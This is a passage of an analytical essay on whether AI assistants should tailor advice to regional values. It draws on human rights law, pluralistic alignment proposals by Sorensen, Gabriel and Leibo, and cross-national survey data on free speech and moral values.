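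In *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Handyside by thirteen votes to one. It found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of its member states, and held that national authorities are usually better placed than an international judge to decide what is needed to protect morals in their countries, because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". They therefore have a margin of appreciation, which is some room to judge for themselves under the Court's supervision. The Court accepted that England might still need to act even though other countries had been more tolerant.

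The same judgment protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb the State or any sector of the population". The Court reconciled the two by considering the book's readers, who were children aged 12 to 18, and the passages that might encourage them to do things that would harm them. It also noted that the authorities later let a revised edition circulate with its anti-authoritarian passages intact, which weakened Handyside's claim that they were really suppressing his politics. Judge Mosler dissented because he was not convinced that the measures had been necessary. Foster's *Fifty years after Handyside* describes the margin the Court accepted as wide. In later cases, however, the Court has allowed much less room for restricting political speech than for protecting morals, so *Handyside* would give a government very little support for acting against the worker's letter.

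The UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, rejects the margin. In paragraph 36 of its comment, it says that it will judge for itself whether a restriction was necessary, and that the scope of freedom of expression "is not to be assessed by reference to a 'margin of appreciation'". It accepts that moral ideas come from many social, philosophical and religious traditions, and concludes that limits meant to protect morals must rest on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". A government with one dominant religion therefore cannot defend a ban by citing that religion alone.

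This second rule may exclude fewer restrictions than it seems to. Confucians, Catholics and Muslims have all taught children to honour their parents, so a government that wanted to restrict disrespectful speech could cite several traditions. It would still have to prove that the restriction was necessary, and it would probably fail.

Both bodies let results differ when circumstances differ, so they accept that the expected harm from a publication, as used in the earlier calculation for request B, can be higher in one country than in another. On morals, the European Court also lets a state choose its own *w*, within limits.

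The Court's reasons for giving countries that freedom don't apply well to a company adjusting its assistant by region. The Court deferred to national legislatures and courts because they were in close contact with their own societies, and it kept the power to overrule them. A product team in California has no such contact with Jakarta, and no court routinely reviews its regional settings.

### What governments have said about regional context

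The Asian governments that took part in the values debate set out their position in the United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration. Paragraph 8 reads as a compromise. It states that human rights "are universal in nature" but must be considered in a changing international context, "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. The preamble objects to "the imposition of incompatible values", but paragraph 7 holds that no violation of human rights can be justified.

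The Declaration's thirty paragraphs never mention harmony, the family or duties to the community, although people often cite it in defence of communal values. Far more of the text concerns sovereignty, non-interference and the conditions that rich countries attach to aid. The Declaration is therefore useful evidence of what governments wanted from one another, but it does little to show that a woman in Lahore should receive different advice about marriage.

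Three months later, governments from every region met in Vienna and reused much of the Bangkok language, but reversed its emphasis on context over universality. Paragraph 5 of the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) opens by acknowledging that the particularities "must be borne in mind", but its main clause gives states the duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". Paragraph 1 calls the universal nature of these rights "beyond question".

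The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) returned to the issue in its non-binding Human Rights Declaration of 2012. Article 7 repeats that all human rights are universal, then adds that their realization must be considered "in the regional and national context", with regard to political, legal, cultural, religious and other backgrounds. HRonlinePH's *ASEAN* (2012) reported that Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and four other organizations had asked ASEAN's foreign ministers that July to remove deference to national systems and all talk of "balancing" rights against responsibilities, but the final text kept both. Wikipedia's *ASEAN Human Rights Declaration* quotes one criticism that individual rights might become "subject to group veto". The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights welcomed ASEAN's commitment to universal norms but urged it to keep any language inconsistent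 with them out of a future binding convention.

Other Asians rejected their governments' account. The *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998), a statement by campaigners that HURIGHTS Osaka republishes, calls theories of Asian values "a thin disguise" for authoritarianism. Neither the campaigners nor the ministers were a representative sample of Asia, but the campaigners were the kind of internal dissenters that a regional default might overlook.

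### What a company should do when the law conflicts with rights

Treaties bind states. For companies, the main international standard is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. These principles are not legally binding. Under Principle 23, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect internationally recognized human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights. According to the official commentary, local conditions may change the risks, but every company has the same responsibility everywhere. If a country makes it impossible to meet that responsibility in full, the company should go as far as it can and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

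Before removing any facts about the forbidden protest, a company can therefore ask which law applies and read that law narrowly. If the statute bans commemorations, the assistant can refuse to plan a vigil and still tell the student what happened. If the statute bans the facts themselves, the company can withhold them only from users in that country and tell those users that something is missing, as OpenAI has promised to do. The BIICL, a legal research institute in London, also lists challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country as options.

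The Principles do not settle when a company should leave. A company that stays takes part in the censorship, but if it leaves, the student also loses help with algebra and English and may turn to a domestic assistant that hides its omissions. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that delay would make irreversible. For an assistant, that would usually mean protecting the record of who asked about the protest before arguing over the wording of the answer, because a year in prison, unlike a missing paragraph, cannot be undone later.

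Request B may not involve a conflict. If no law forbids writing a critical letter, and a minister has only hinted that such letters are unwelcome, the company has no legal duty that conflicts with the worker's rights. Making its assistant refuse anyway may be a sensible business decision, but the company cannot cite Principle 23 to justify it.

### Generative AI and the limits of the law

Human rights bodies have begun to apply these rules to generative AI. In October 2025, the officials who monitor free expression for the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. They apply the three-part test to states that restrict information in response to AI, and they ask companies to follow the Guiding Principles.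 They also want companies to apply certain policies consistently across regions while "taking into account the particularity of each context". Those policies concern fair data, privacy and the rights of others, so the passage only weakly supports uniform advice.

The declaration's remarks on opinion are more relevant. The four officials warn that personalized AI can steer people's views, suppress dissent or favour government narratives, and they treat the right to form opinions without non-consensual manipulation as absolute. On that view, a hidden slant towards family or state would be harder to defend than an open refusal. But they don't specify how much influence counts as manipulation, and it would be a stretch to apply the term to a single suggestion that someone talk to their parents.

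The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains warnings that support both adapting an assistant to a region and being careful in doing so. Widely used systems can make expression more uniform and dilute distinct languages and cultures, which is a reason to localize. Systems that remember or infer a user's identity can also treat people differently because of it, which is a reason to be careful about guessing someone's values from their nationality. The note also warns that badly designed filters can, in the worst case, amount to censorship.

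When the Council of Europe adopted the note in December 2025, the European Court had not ruled on generative AI, and lawyers disagreed about whether text written with AI's help deserves the same protection as other human expression. The note suggests considering, among other things, how much agency the person had and how closely the output reflects what they meant. A worker who supplies the complaint, corrects the draft and signs it has a strong claim on both counts. The student's case rests more on the right to receive information.

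Irene Khan, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, made corporate power a main theme of her final report in June 2026. Dawn's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'* (2026) quotes her as saying that this freedom has been "privatised, monetised, manipulated, and unlawfully restricted". CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* reports that she called for independent regulation and more transparency from companies, and repeated that restrictions must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. These proposals would make an assistant's regional settings easier to see, but would not determine what those settings should be.

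Article 19 was written to restrain governments, which makes it difficult to apply to a company's AI assistant. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people from private interference with expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. But it is doubtful that anyone has a right to a particular company's help with a letter. A company may also be stricter than a state could be, as OpenAI is when it rules out a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities. At the same time, a company does not have to refuse everything a state would be allowed to ban. In *Handyside*, the European Court of Human Rights stressed that the Convention permits states to restrict expression but never compels them to.

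Human rights law limits the assistant least on request A. Article 23 of the Covenant requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so an assistant in any country would misstate international law if it told the woman that her parents could lawfully marry her off against her will. If it gets that right, it could begin by asking what her parents admire in the man or what she feels is missing, and the Covenant rules out neither opening in Lahore or Manchester.

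## Design proposals for serving users with different values

Human rights law permits either opening to request A, so the assistant's designers must choose between them. AI researchers treat that choice as part of alignment, which means getting a model to behave in line with human values. A common training method collects people's ratings of a model's answers and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected that this fits the model to an average person and treats disagreement among raters as noise. They proposed three other designs, and later papers have largely kept their terminology.

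### Three designs and one question

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. In request A, the assistant might explain that some people would accept the match because affection can grow after a wedding, some would decline because she feels nothing for the man now, and others would ask both families for more time. This design mostly doesn't apply to request C, because there is a correct answer about what happened at the protest.

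To find the Overton window, a company could survey people, group similar answers and drop those with too little support. If it sets the threshold too low, the assistant will give views with little support the same standing as widely held ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, but someone who asked what to do may not want to know how popular each answer is. The engineering has become simpler. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give the range of views.

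A steerable model takes both a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value, and its answer has to follow from that attribute. For request A, the assistant helps the woman see the match as her parents do if the attribute is "puts family first", and helps her decline if it is "puts personal choice first". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization as steering, and in this case they differ in who chooses the attribute. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steering with "user sovereignty", a term that is accurate when the woman sets the attribute herself but fits poorly when a company sets it from her internet address.

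Steering a model by nationality also leaves much undecided. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a philosophical framework may give one faithful answer to a dilemma, while the members of a population may disagree about it. The instruction "Answer as a Pakistani would" therefore doesn't determine what the assistant should say to a particular user, and a model that answers confidently anyway is probably drawing on a stereotype.

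A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of people in Lahore would tell the woman to accept and 30% would tell her to decline, the assistant would recommend accepting in about 70% of conversations. If she asked in two separate conversations, she would have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting opposite recommendations. A researcher piloting a survey in Lahore needs this variation, because a simulated public that always agreed would be useless, but someone who wants advice about her marriage does not. The company could remove the randomness by always giving the majority's answer, but the model would then omit the views of the other 30% and no longer match the population.

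Only the steerable and distributional designs raise the regional question directly, because a steerable model can take a culture as an input and a distributional model needs a target population. An Overton model's answer depends only on the question, so the woman gets the same range of views in Lahore and Manchester, provided the company draws that range from people everywhere. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how a model should respond to disagreement from whose judgments should define success, and describes ranges drawn for particular groups as an opportunity. If a company polled only one country to decide what was reasonable, the answer could leave out an option that few people there supported, even if the woman asking was considering it.

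### Gabriel's fair principles

Somebody must also decide which attributes are acceptable, since few people would want to let a father set his daughter's assistant to "persuade her to obey". Polls cannot settle this. Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that studying what people do or believe cannot show what an AI system ought to do, because people may be mistaken.

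Gabriel doubts that any current moral theory contains the whole truth. Drawing on Rawls, he adds that even if one did, its supporters could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it. He concludes that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, perhaps for different reasons.

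One candidate is to align AI with the principles of justice that each society endorses, which comes close to a regional default. Gabriel finds this appealing but gives three reasons why it can succeed only up to a point:

- Some societies widely support practices that are oppressive, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there.
- Societies with decent principles can still come into conflict with one another.
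- Advanced AI may be a global technology that companies cannot easily divide up by country.

The point about oppression is the most important for request A, because it applies even when most neighbours approve of the pressure on her. Conflict between societies matters less, since a marriage in Lahore seldom affects anyone in Copenhagen. But such conflict could matter a great deal to a daughter in Manchester whose parents live in Lahore. The claim about global technology is weaker than it was in 2020, because a company can now give each country its own system prompt or LoRA add-on.

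Gabriel looks for more widely shared principles in human rights, voting and Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone behind the veil would not know whether she was the reluctant daughter, the anxious mother or the cousin who likes the daughter's suitor. She would have good reason to want an assistant that any of them could redirect, and Gabriel tentatively expects such people to value human control over AI. It is much less clear whether she could decide if the first reply should begin with the parents, because she would not know how much she cares about family.

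The main difficulty with fair principles is that those that win wide agreement tend to be too general to guide an answer. Gabriel acknowledges that human rights have this problem. He also cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, such as transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented in that debate, so he considers talk of a global consensus premature. His principles can rule out an assistant that deceives the woman, but two companies could both follow them and still build assistants that open their replies differently.

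### Leibo and colleagues' case for local norms

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They argue that real disagreements often survive education and free discussion, and that societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise manage the conflicts. They therefore argue that an AI system should behave appropriately for its setting, much as a person speaks differently in a library than in a casino.

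Leibo and colleagues make the practical argument that a lack of context leads to bland assistants. A model that receives only a line of text cannot tell where it is being used or who is asking, so its designers choose defaults mild enough for the strictest setting. Leibo and colleagues would supply more context, including the user's region and social role, and would let communities shape the assistants they use. The maker of the underlying model would keep basic safety limits, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority. In request A, a marriage bureau in Lahore, a university counselling service and a women's shelter could each adapt the same model, and the bureau's version would probably begin with the parents. The woman could choose among them if she knew all three existed and could use them without her family noticing.

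A company has to release its product under real conditions, even if, as believers in convergence can argue, disagreement under those conditions proves little about ideal ones. A more serious objection concerns who shapes the norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, accepts that norms need not be fair or efficient. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes sanctions, meaning approval and disapproval, as "the very engine that generates" norms. Leibo and colleagues want assistants to keep learning from sanctions. But the bureau's assistant would then learn from an uncle who complains that it encourages disobedience, and might get no feedback from a niece who is afraid of him.

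Leibo and colleagues deny that their view is relativist, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions keep the peace whatever the local norms are. Such research can identify arrangements that last, but an arrangement can last because the people it harms cannot object. Their list of authorities includes individual users, which gives the woman some protection. How much protection she gets depends on whether she can overrule the bureau, and their four proposed principles do not settle that.

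Their position is riskier for request C. They largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, and hold that standards of evidence vary between cultures as other norms do. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, and they do not defend censorship. But a ministry could still present silence about the protest as consistent with local standards of evidence, and a company that had given up the distinction between fact and opinion would find it harder to reply that the deaths happened.

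### A starting point that the user can revise

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the Re3Culture dataset, proposes a middle position. It suggests that when an assistant knows little about a user, it can use information about the user's community as a prior, meaning a first estimate that later evidence revises. This prior "should not override a user's expressed values or substitute for contextual observations".

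A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a prior could work. Suppose that 70% of users in a region want advice that starts with the family. The woman mentions that she hasn't told her parents about her doubts, a remark that 20% of family-first users and 60% of the others would make. The probability that she wants family-first advice becomes

(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.44.

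One remark has made the guess based on her region more likely wrong than right. If she then says she has decided to refuse, the assistant no longer needs to guess.

Yao and colleagues state this position in an appendix and do not test an assistant that follows it. Their experiments examine how much one can infer about a person's values from their community. They recruited 924 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, screening for long familiarity with the culture and selecting for variety in age, gender, and region or ethnicity. Participants completed two standard questionnaires about general values, then chose topics, wrote three to five rules of conduct for each, and picked questions they rated as important, culturally distinctive and realistic. For every question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid, once as they thought their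 community would and once for themselves. This produced 6,402 paired records.

The results support using a weak prior. Samples from another culture matched a community's values less well than small random samples from the community itself, so culture is informative. But on one of the general questionnaires, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Knowing someone's age or ethnicity may therefore help nearly as much as knowing their country.

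General values also predicted specific judgments poorly. Participants' questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a concrete situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking also changed with the topic. Averaged across the four cultures, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but far less on personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). A company that set a single *w* for all of South Korea would therefore be wrong about one topic or the other, even for a typical user.

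Asking a model to simulate members of a community is no substitute for this evidence. In nearly all the cultures tested, the simulated members' answers were closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants themselves believed. An assistant told that a user is Korean may therefore base its response on what Koreans think other Koreans believe.

Some features of the study probably exaggerate differences. Participants answered only questions they had rated as culturally distinctive, which favours contrasts between countries. Reviewers sent work back when more than 80% of a person's paired answers were highly similar, which may have widened the gap between personal and communal views. The list of values came from models playing cultural roles, although participants could add their own. No participants represented Pakistan, so the study provides no direct estimate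 for the woman in Lahore.

### Regional defaults compared with personalization

If individuals differ this much, a company might skip the region and adapt to each user. Yao and colleagues object that personalization requires a lot of data about each person and has little to offer a new user. They also argue that individual preferences cannot settle every social question. One of their sample tasks is a message declining a blind date arranged by one's elders without hurting their feelings. The user has already decided to decline, but the politeness of the message depends on how the elders will read it. Local knowledge can help the assistant word the message without changing how much weight it gives to harmony.

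A regional default needs only the user's location and some reliable evidence about the people who live there. It works from the first message and doesn't require storing information about individual users. It fails local dissenters, recent migrants and members of minorities, especially when they don't realize they can change it. Personalization can serve these people once they have explained their values, but it serves them badly if they are too cautious to do so. It also creates a record of what they said, so a woman who shares a phone with her brother may be safer with an assistant that remembers nothing.

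A company's inferences from users' behaviour are less reliable than what users tell it. Yao and colleagues analysed an existing set of conversations about values and controversial subjects in which people had chosen between answers and explained why. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. If the woman approves of a well-organized reply that happens to favour refusal, the company may wrongly record that she values independence.

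Personalization can also lead an assistant to flatter its user. After a quarrel, the woman complains about her mother, and the assistant takes her side. She rates the reply highly, so the next one is a little more sympathetic, and by the time the suitor appears the assistant has stopped mentioning anything her mother might be right about. It is uncertain how often this would happen, but it is more likely if a company rewards its model for pleasing each user. An assistant with a regional default would be biased towards her neighbours' views instead, but it could at least present an argument she hadn't already made.

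An accurate profile can also make it harder for a person to change. What she said about duty at 19 may still shape the advice she gets at 26. If she learned to defer because her family punished disagreement, an assistant that follows her stated values will help her keep deferring. Gabriel warns against aligning AI with expressed intentions or revealed preferences alone, partly because people can be imprudent or wrong. But the assistant should not decide that she secretly wants to rebel, since that would replace her judgment with the company's.

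A milder remedy combines two of the designs. The assistant could let her stated values determine what it helps her do, but still mention the best opposing reason when a decision is serious and hard to undo. It could also show her what it has recorded and let her edit or delete it. She could then remove "values independence" after making up with her mother. Until she did, though, her brother could also read it.

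## What surveys show about moral differences between and within countries

A company that wants a regional default has to know what people in the region think. The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 70% for the share of users who want family-first advice, and only a survey could replace it with a real one. Pollsters have asked about government censorship far more often than about arranged marriage, so the evidence is better for requests B and C than for request A.

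### Free speech in 35 countries

*Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent study, in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 40,494 adults outside the United States between January and May 2024. Pew interviewed people face to face in 20 countries, by telephone in 13, and through standing panels in Australia and the United States. One question was how important it is that people can say what they want in their country without state or government censorship. Across the 35 countries, a median of 59% answered "very important" and a median of 27% answered "somewhat important".

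Germany had the highest share of people calling free speech "very important", at 87%, and Singapore the lowest, at 35%. That 52-point gap exaggerates the disagreement, because adding the "somewhat important" answers brings the figures to 96% in Germany and 80% in Singapore. Most Singaporeans want free speech, but they are less likely than Germans to feel strongly about it.

People in Europe and Latin America tended to give stronger answers than people in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, with many exceptions. South Korea (59%) and Japan (57%) ranked above Poland (53%) and Australia (50%), and Turkey (69%) above the United Kingdom (66%).

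Some differences within countries are about as large as those between them. Among South Koreans with more education, 65% call a free press very important, close to the American figure of 67%. Among those with less education, the share is 40%, the same as in Singapore. Less educated South Koreans were more likely to give no answer, which accounts for part of this gap. But Pew found that more educated adults valued press freedom more in 24 of the 35 countries. A company with one setting for South Korea would have to choose between these groups or use an average that fits neither.

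Opinions also change quickly. In Turkey, the share of people calling a free press very important rose from 45% in 2015 to 71% in 2024, and the share for free speech rose from 43% to 69%. Indonesia's figure for free speech rose from 29% to 44% over the same years. In the United States, 49% of Democrats called free speech very important in spring 2024 and 63% did a year later, after Donald Trump returned to office, while the Republican figure fell from 67% to 62%. So the answers partly reflect how people feel about whoever governs them. A company that had set its Turkish default from the 2015 figures would have been badly out of date by 2024.

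### Offensive speech and the law

Few people anywhere oppose free speech in general, but people disagree more when asked about particular statements. In *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025) report a survey of 33 countries that they carried out in October 2024 for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression.

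The Future of Free Speech's *Global Survey 2025* (2025) combines eight questions into an index. Three concern censorship of private speech, the media and the internet. The other five ask whether people should be able to criticize the government, offend the respondent's religion, offend minorities, support homosexual relationships or insult the national flag. National scores ranged from 54 to 88. Norway scored 87.9, the United States 80.7, India 62.6 and Malaysia 55.4.

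Support for free speech depends heavily on its target. *Who Cares about Free Speech?* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan 2021) found that, in the previous round, the median share who would allow criticism of the government was 90%, compared with 61% for statements offensive to the respondent's own religion and 43% for statements offensive to minorities. Even in India, where support for allowing criticism of the government was lowest, about two-thirds were in favour. The worker in request B, who wants to criticize local officials, therefore has majority support in every country surveyed.

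A single ranking can be misleading, as Germany's results show. Germans rank first in Pew's table on free speech in general, but in 2021 only about a third of them would have allowed statements offensive to minorities, which put Germany between Egypt and Malaysia. Memories of Nazism probably explain much of this. Giving Germany one value of *w*, the weight on cohesion in the earlier formula, would mean ignoring one of the two results.

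Skaaning and Krishnarajan also compared their 2021 scores with ratings of actual freedom of expression by V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to assess each country. The correlation was 0.55, so public support and actual freedom share about 30% of their variation. In the 2024 survey, The Future of Free Speech (2025) found that India, Hungary and Venezuela had much less freedom than their people's answers would suggest. Support was only moderate in India, but Hungary scored 85.5 and Venezuela 81.8, both above the United States. A company that inferred people's values from official restrictions in those two countries would conclude that support for free expression was low when it was high.

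Kenya, Tunisia and Nigeria had the opposite mismatch in 2021, with more freedom of expression than the public's survey answers would predict. Many users there would probably find an assistant too permissive if it helped with everything the law allows. The law is therefore a poor guide to values in both kinds of country, although a company must still obey it.

The 2024 survey added questions about generative AI, and the think tank's executive director described the answers in *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by the American free-speech organization FIRE. In every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. No more than 38% in any country approved of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) of politicians. In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option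 was for governments and technology companies to regulate AI together. The director argues against such restrictions, so he had no motive to exaggerate public support for them.

Even in the countries most tolerant of offensive speech by people, respondents seem to want AI to be more restrained. This doesn't show that Norwegians would want an assistant to refuse to help with the worker's letter or to hide the history of a protest, because the reported questions concern offensive content and fakes, and a signed complaint about officials is neither.

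### Fear, translation and rating scales

People may not tell an interviewer what they think, especially where the government punishes dissent. To measure this, Skaaning and Krishnarajan ran list experiments in 2021. Half the respondents see a list of, for example, four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half do the same with a list that adds a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

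Skaaning and Krishnarajan compared these estimates with direct answers and found that Russians were 36 points more willing to allow criticism of their own religion than they had said, and Turks 22 points. But people in all 33 countries overstated how much they cared about being able to criticize the government, by 3 to 32 points.

This second result is surprising, because fear of the state should make people understate their wish to criticize it. A more likely cause is that respondents everywhere know good citizens are supposed to value free speech. But list experiments are noisy. In Hungary, the estimate for religious criticism was 28 points below the direct answer, and it is hard to see why Hungarians alone would exaggerate their tolerance so much.

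What respondents are told before a question can also change their answers. Skaaning and Krishnarajan told some respondents that fake news was spreading widely on social media and others that social media widely repressed free speech, then asked who should regulate social media. Respondents who were told about repression supported regulation less, particularly in Latin America and Africa.

The surveys are also limited by whom they sampled and which countries they covered. All the 2021 respondents belonged to online panels, and in Pakistan the researchers matched them to the population only by age and gender. If the panel had too many educated city dwellers, and if more educated Pakistanis are more supportive of free expression, as is true in most of Pew's countries, then Pakistan's true score was even lower than the low one reported. Russia and Egypt took part in 2021 but not in 2024, and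 neither Pew nor the 2024 index covered China. For request C, there is no comparable figure from the country where the student's question may be most dangerous.

Comparisons between countries also depend on people using rating scales in the same way. Suppose a Singaporean and a German care equally about free speech, but the Singaporean saves "very important" for matters of life and death. Pew would record a difference in values when they differed only in how they used the scale. Such response styles might account for part of the gap between Singapore's 35% and Germany's 87%. They are less likely to explain Turkey's rise between 2015 and 2024, since Turks presumably used the scale in much the same way in both years.

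A translated word may also bring different things to mind in different countries. A Chinese respondent who reads that people should preserve *he* (harmony) may think of Yan Zi's minister, who serves harmony by objecting to the ruler's plan. An American who reads "harmony" may think of a dinner at which nobody mentions politics. Both could tick "agree" while approving of very different behaviour. A careful survey team has a second translator put the question back into the original language, which catches plain errors but may miss a difference like this one.

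### The map of values

The best-known evidence on values beyond free speech comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned people in many countries since 1981. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that much of the variation between countries falls along two dimensions, which they used as the axes of a map. As *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* explains, the first axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, parent-child ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which put less emphasis on these. The second runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as equality and having a say in decisions.

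Researchers use WVS answers to audit and train AI models, so the map's limits matter beyond political science. The map has no axis for communal harmony. A country's position near the traditional end could reflect devotion to God, respect for parents or national pride, and an assistant would need to know which. The map also places each country at a single point, which hides differences among its people. According to *Cultural values and digital gap*, the 2023 version sorts countries into eight groups. One of them, "African-Islamic", is broad enough to include people with very little in common.

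Countries have also grown further apart on many of the values surveyed. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed WVS answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured the spread of the national averages in each wave. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for questions about tolerance of individual choices and about obedience, the subject closest to request A. It rose by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality and by 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

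Australians and Pakistanis have moved further apart in their views on obedience and divorce. When the World Values Survey first covered the two countries, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18% and 49%. On whether divorce is justifiable, with 1 as the most accepting answer, Australians moved from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistanis only from 0.10 to 0.15.

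On the seven questions that diverged most, averages rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed fairly stable in Asia and Africa. An assistant whose designers follow opinion in California could therefore become steadily more foreign to users in Lahore even if opinion in Lahore stayed the same. Wealth alone does not close the gap. Income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, yet acceptance of homosexuality rose by 0.25 in Canada and 0.15 in Hong Kong, where it had started lower.

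These findings are the best survey evidence for regional defaults. Neighboring countries have also become more alike, so labels such as "East Asia" and "Northern Europe" now describe people's values somewhat better than they did in the 1980s. But the divergence slowed: among 33 countries with data from each decade, Jackson and Medvedev found that it clearly increased between the 1990s and the 2000s but did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. They also warn that different survey questions might give different results, and that the samples may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

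People can agree on moral basics and still have different priorities. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation, including helping relatives, returning favours, deferring to superiors and dividing things fairly. The judgments were almost always favourable. The woman in request A and her parents probably agree that a daughter owes her family something, but they disagree about whether she owes it this marriage. A list of behaviour that societies generally approve of cannot settle that question.

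Psychologists have often summarized such disagreements with a single scale from Western individualism to Eastern collectivism. Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy*, surveyed more than 7,000 adults in 33 nations and found that they needed seven scales to describe the differences. One runs from self-expression to harmony, and another runs from self-reliance to dependence on others. Cultural groups combined independence on some scales with interdependence on others. A user who relies on relatives for money and housing may still argue with them constantly, so an assistant would misjudge her if it assumed that she defers to them.

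Countries also differ in how strictly people enforce their norms. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (2011), Gelfand and colleagues compared 33 nations and called those with strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them "tight". Pakistan was among the tightest and Ukraine among the loosest. Norway was on the tight side, although it now leads the free speech index. Norwegians can evidently expect a good deal of conformity from their neighbours and still want the law to let them say what they like. An assistant in Norway might therefore help write a letter to a neighbour without reluctance, but keep the tone tactful.

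### How much two countries overlap

National averages alone can't show how many people a regional default would serve badly, because that depends on how much the averages differ compared with how much people vary within each country.

Suppose that people's preference for personal choice over family duty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each of two countries. Both curves have the same spread, and the averages differ by *d* standard deviations. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then the curves overlap by

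2Φ(−*d*/2).

With *d* = 0.5, the two countries' distributions overlap by 2Φ(−0.25) = 2 × 0.401, or about 80%. In the more family-minded country, 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 31% of people, are more individualist than the other country's average. If one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the family-minded country would be the more individualist of the two 36% of the time.

The same model gives a rough idea of what a regional default would achieve. Suppose that everyone above the midpoint between the two averages wants advice that starts with personal choice, that everyone below it wants advice that starts with the family, and that the countries have equal numbers of users. A worldwide default of either kind would then be wrong for half of all users. A separate default for each country would do better, by an amount that depends on *d*:

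| Difference between averages (*d*) | Overlap | Family-minded country above the other's average | Users a regional default gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 32% | 2% | 16% |

At *d* = 0.5, the company would cut the share of users who get the wrong opening from 50% to 40%. That is a real gain, but the assistant would serve the remaining 40% better by asking them a question.

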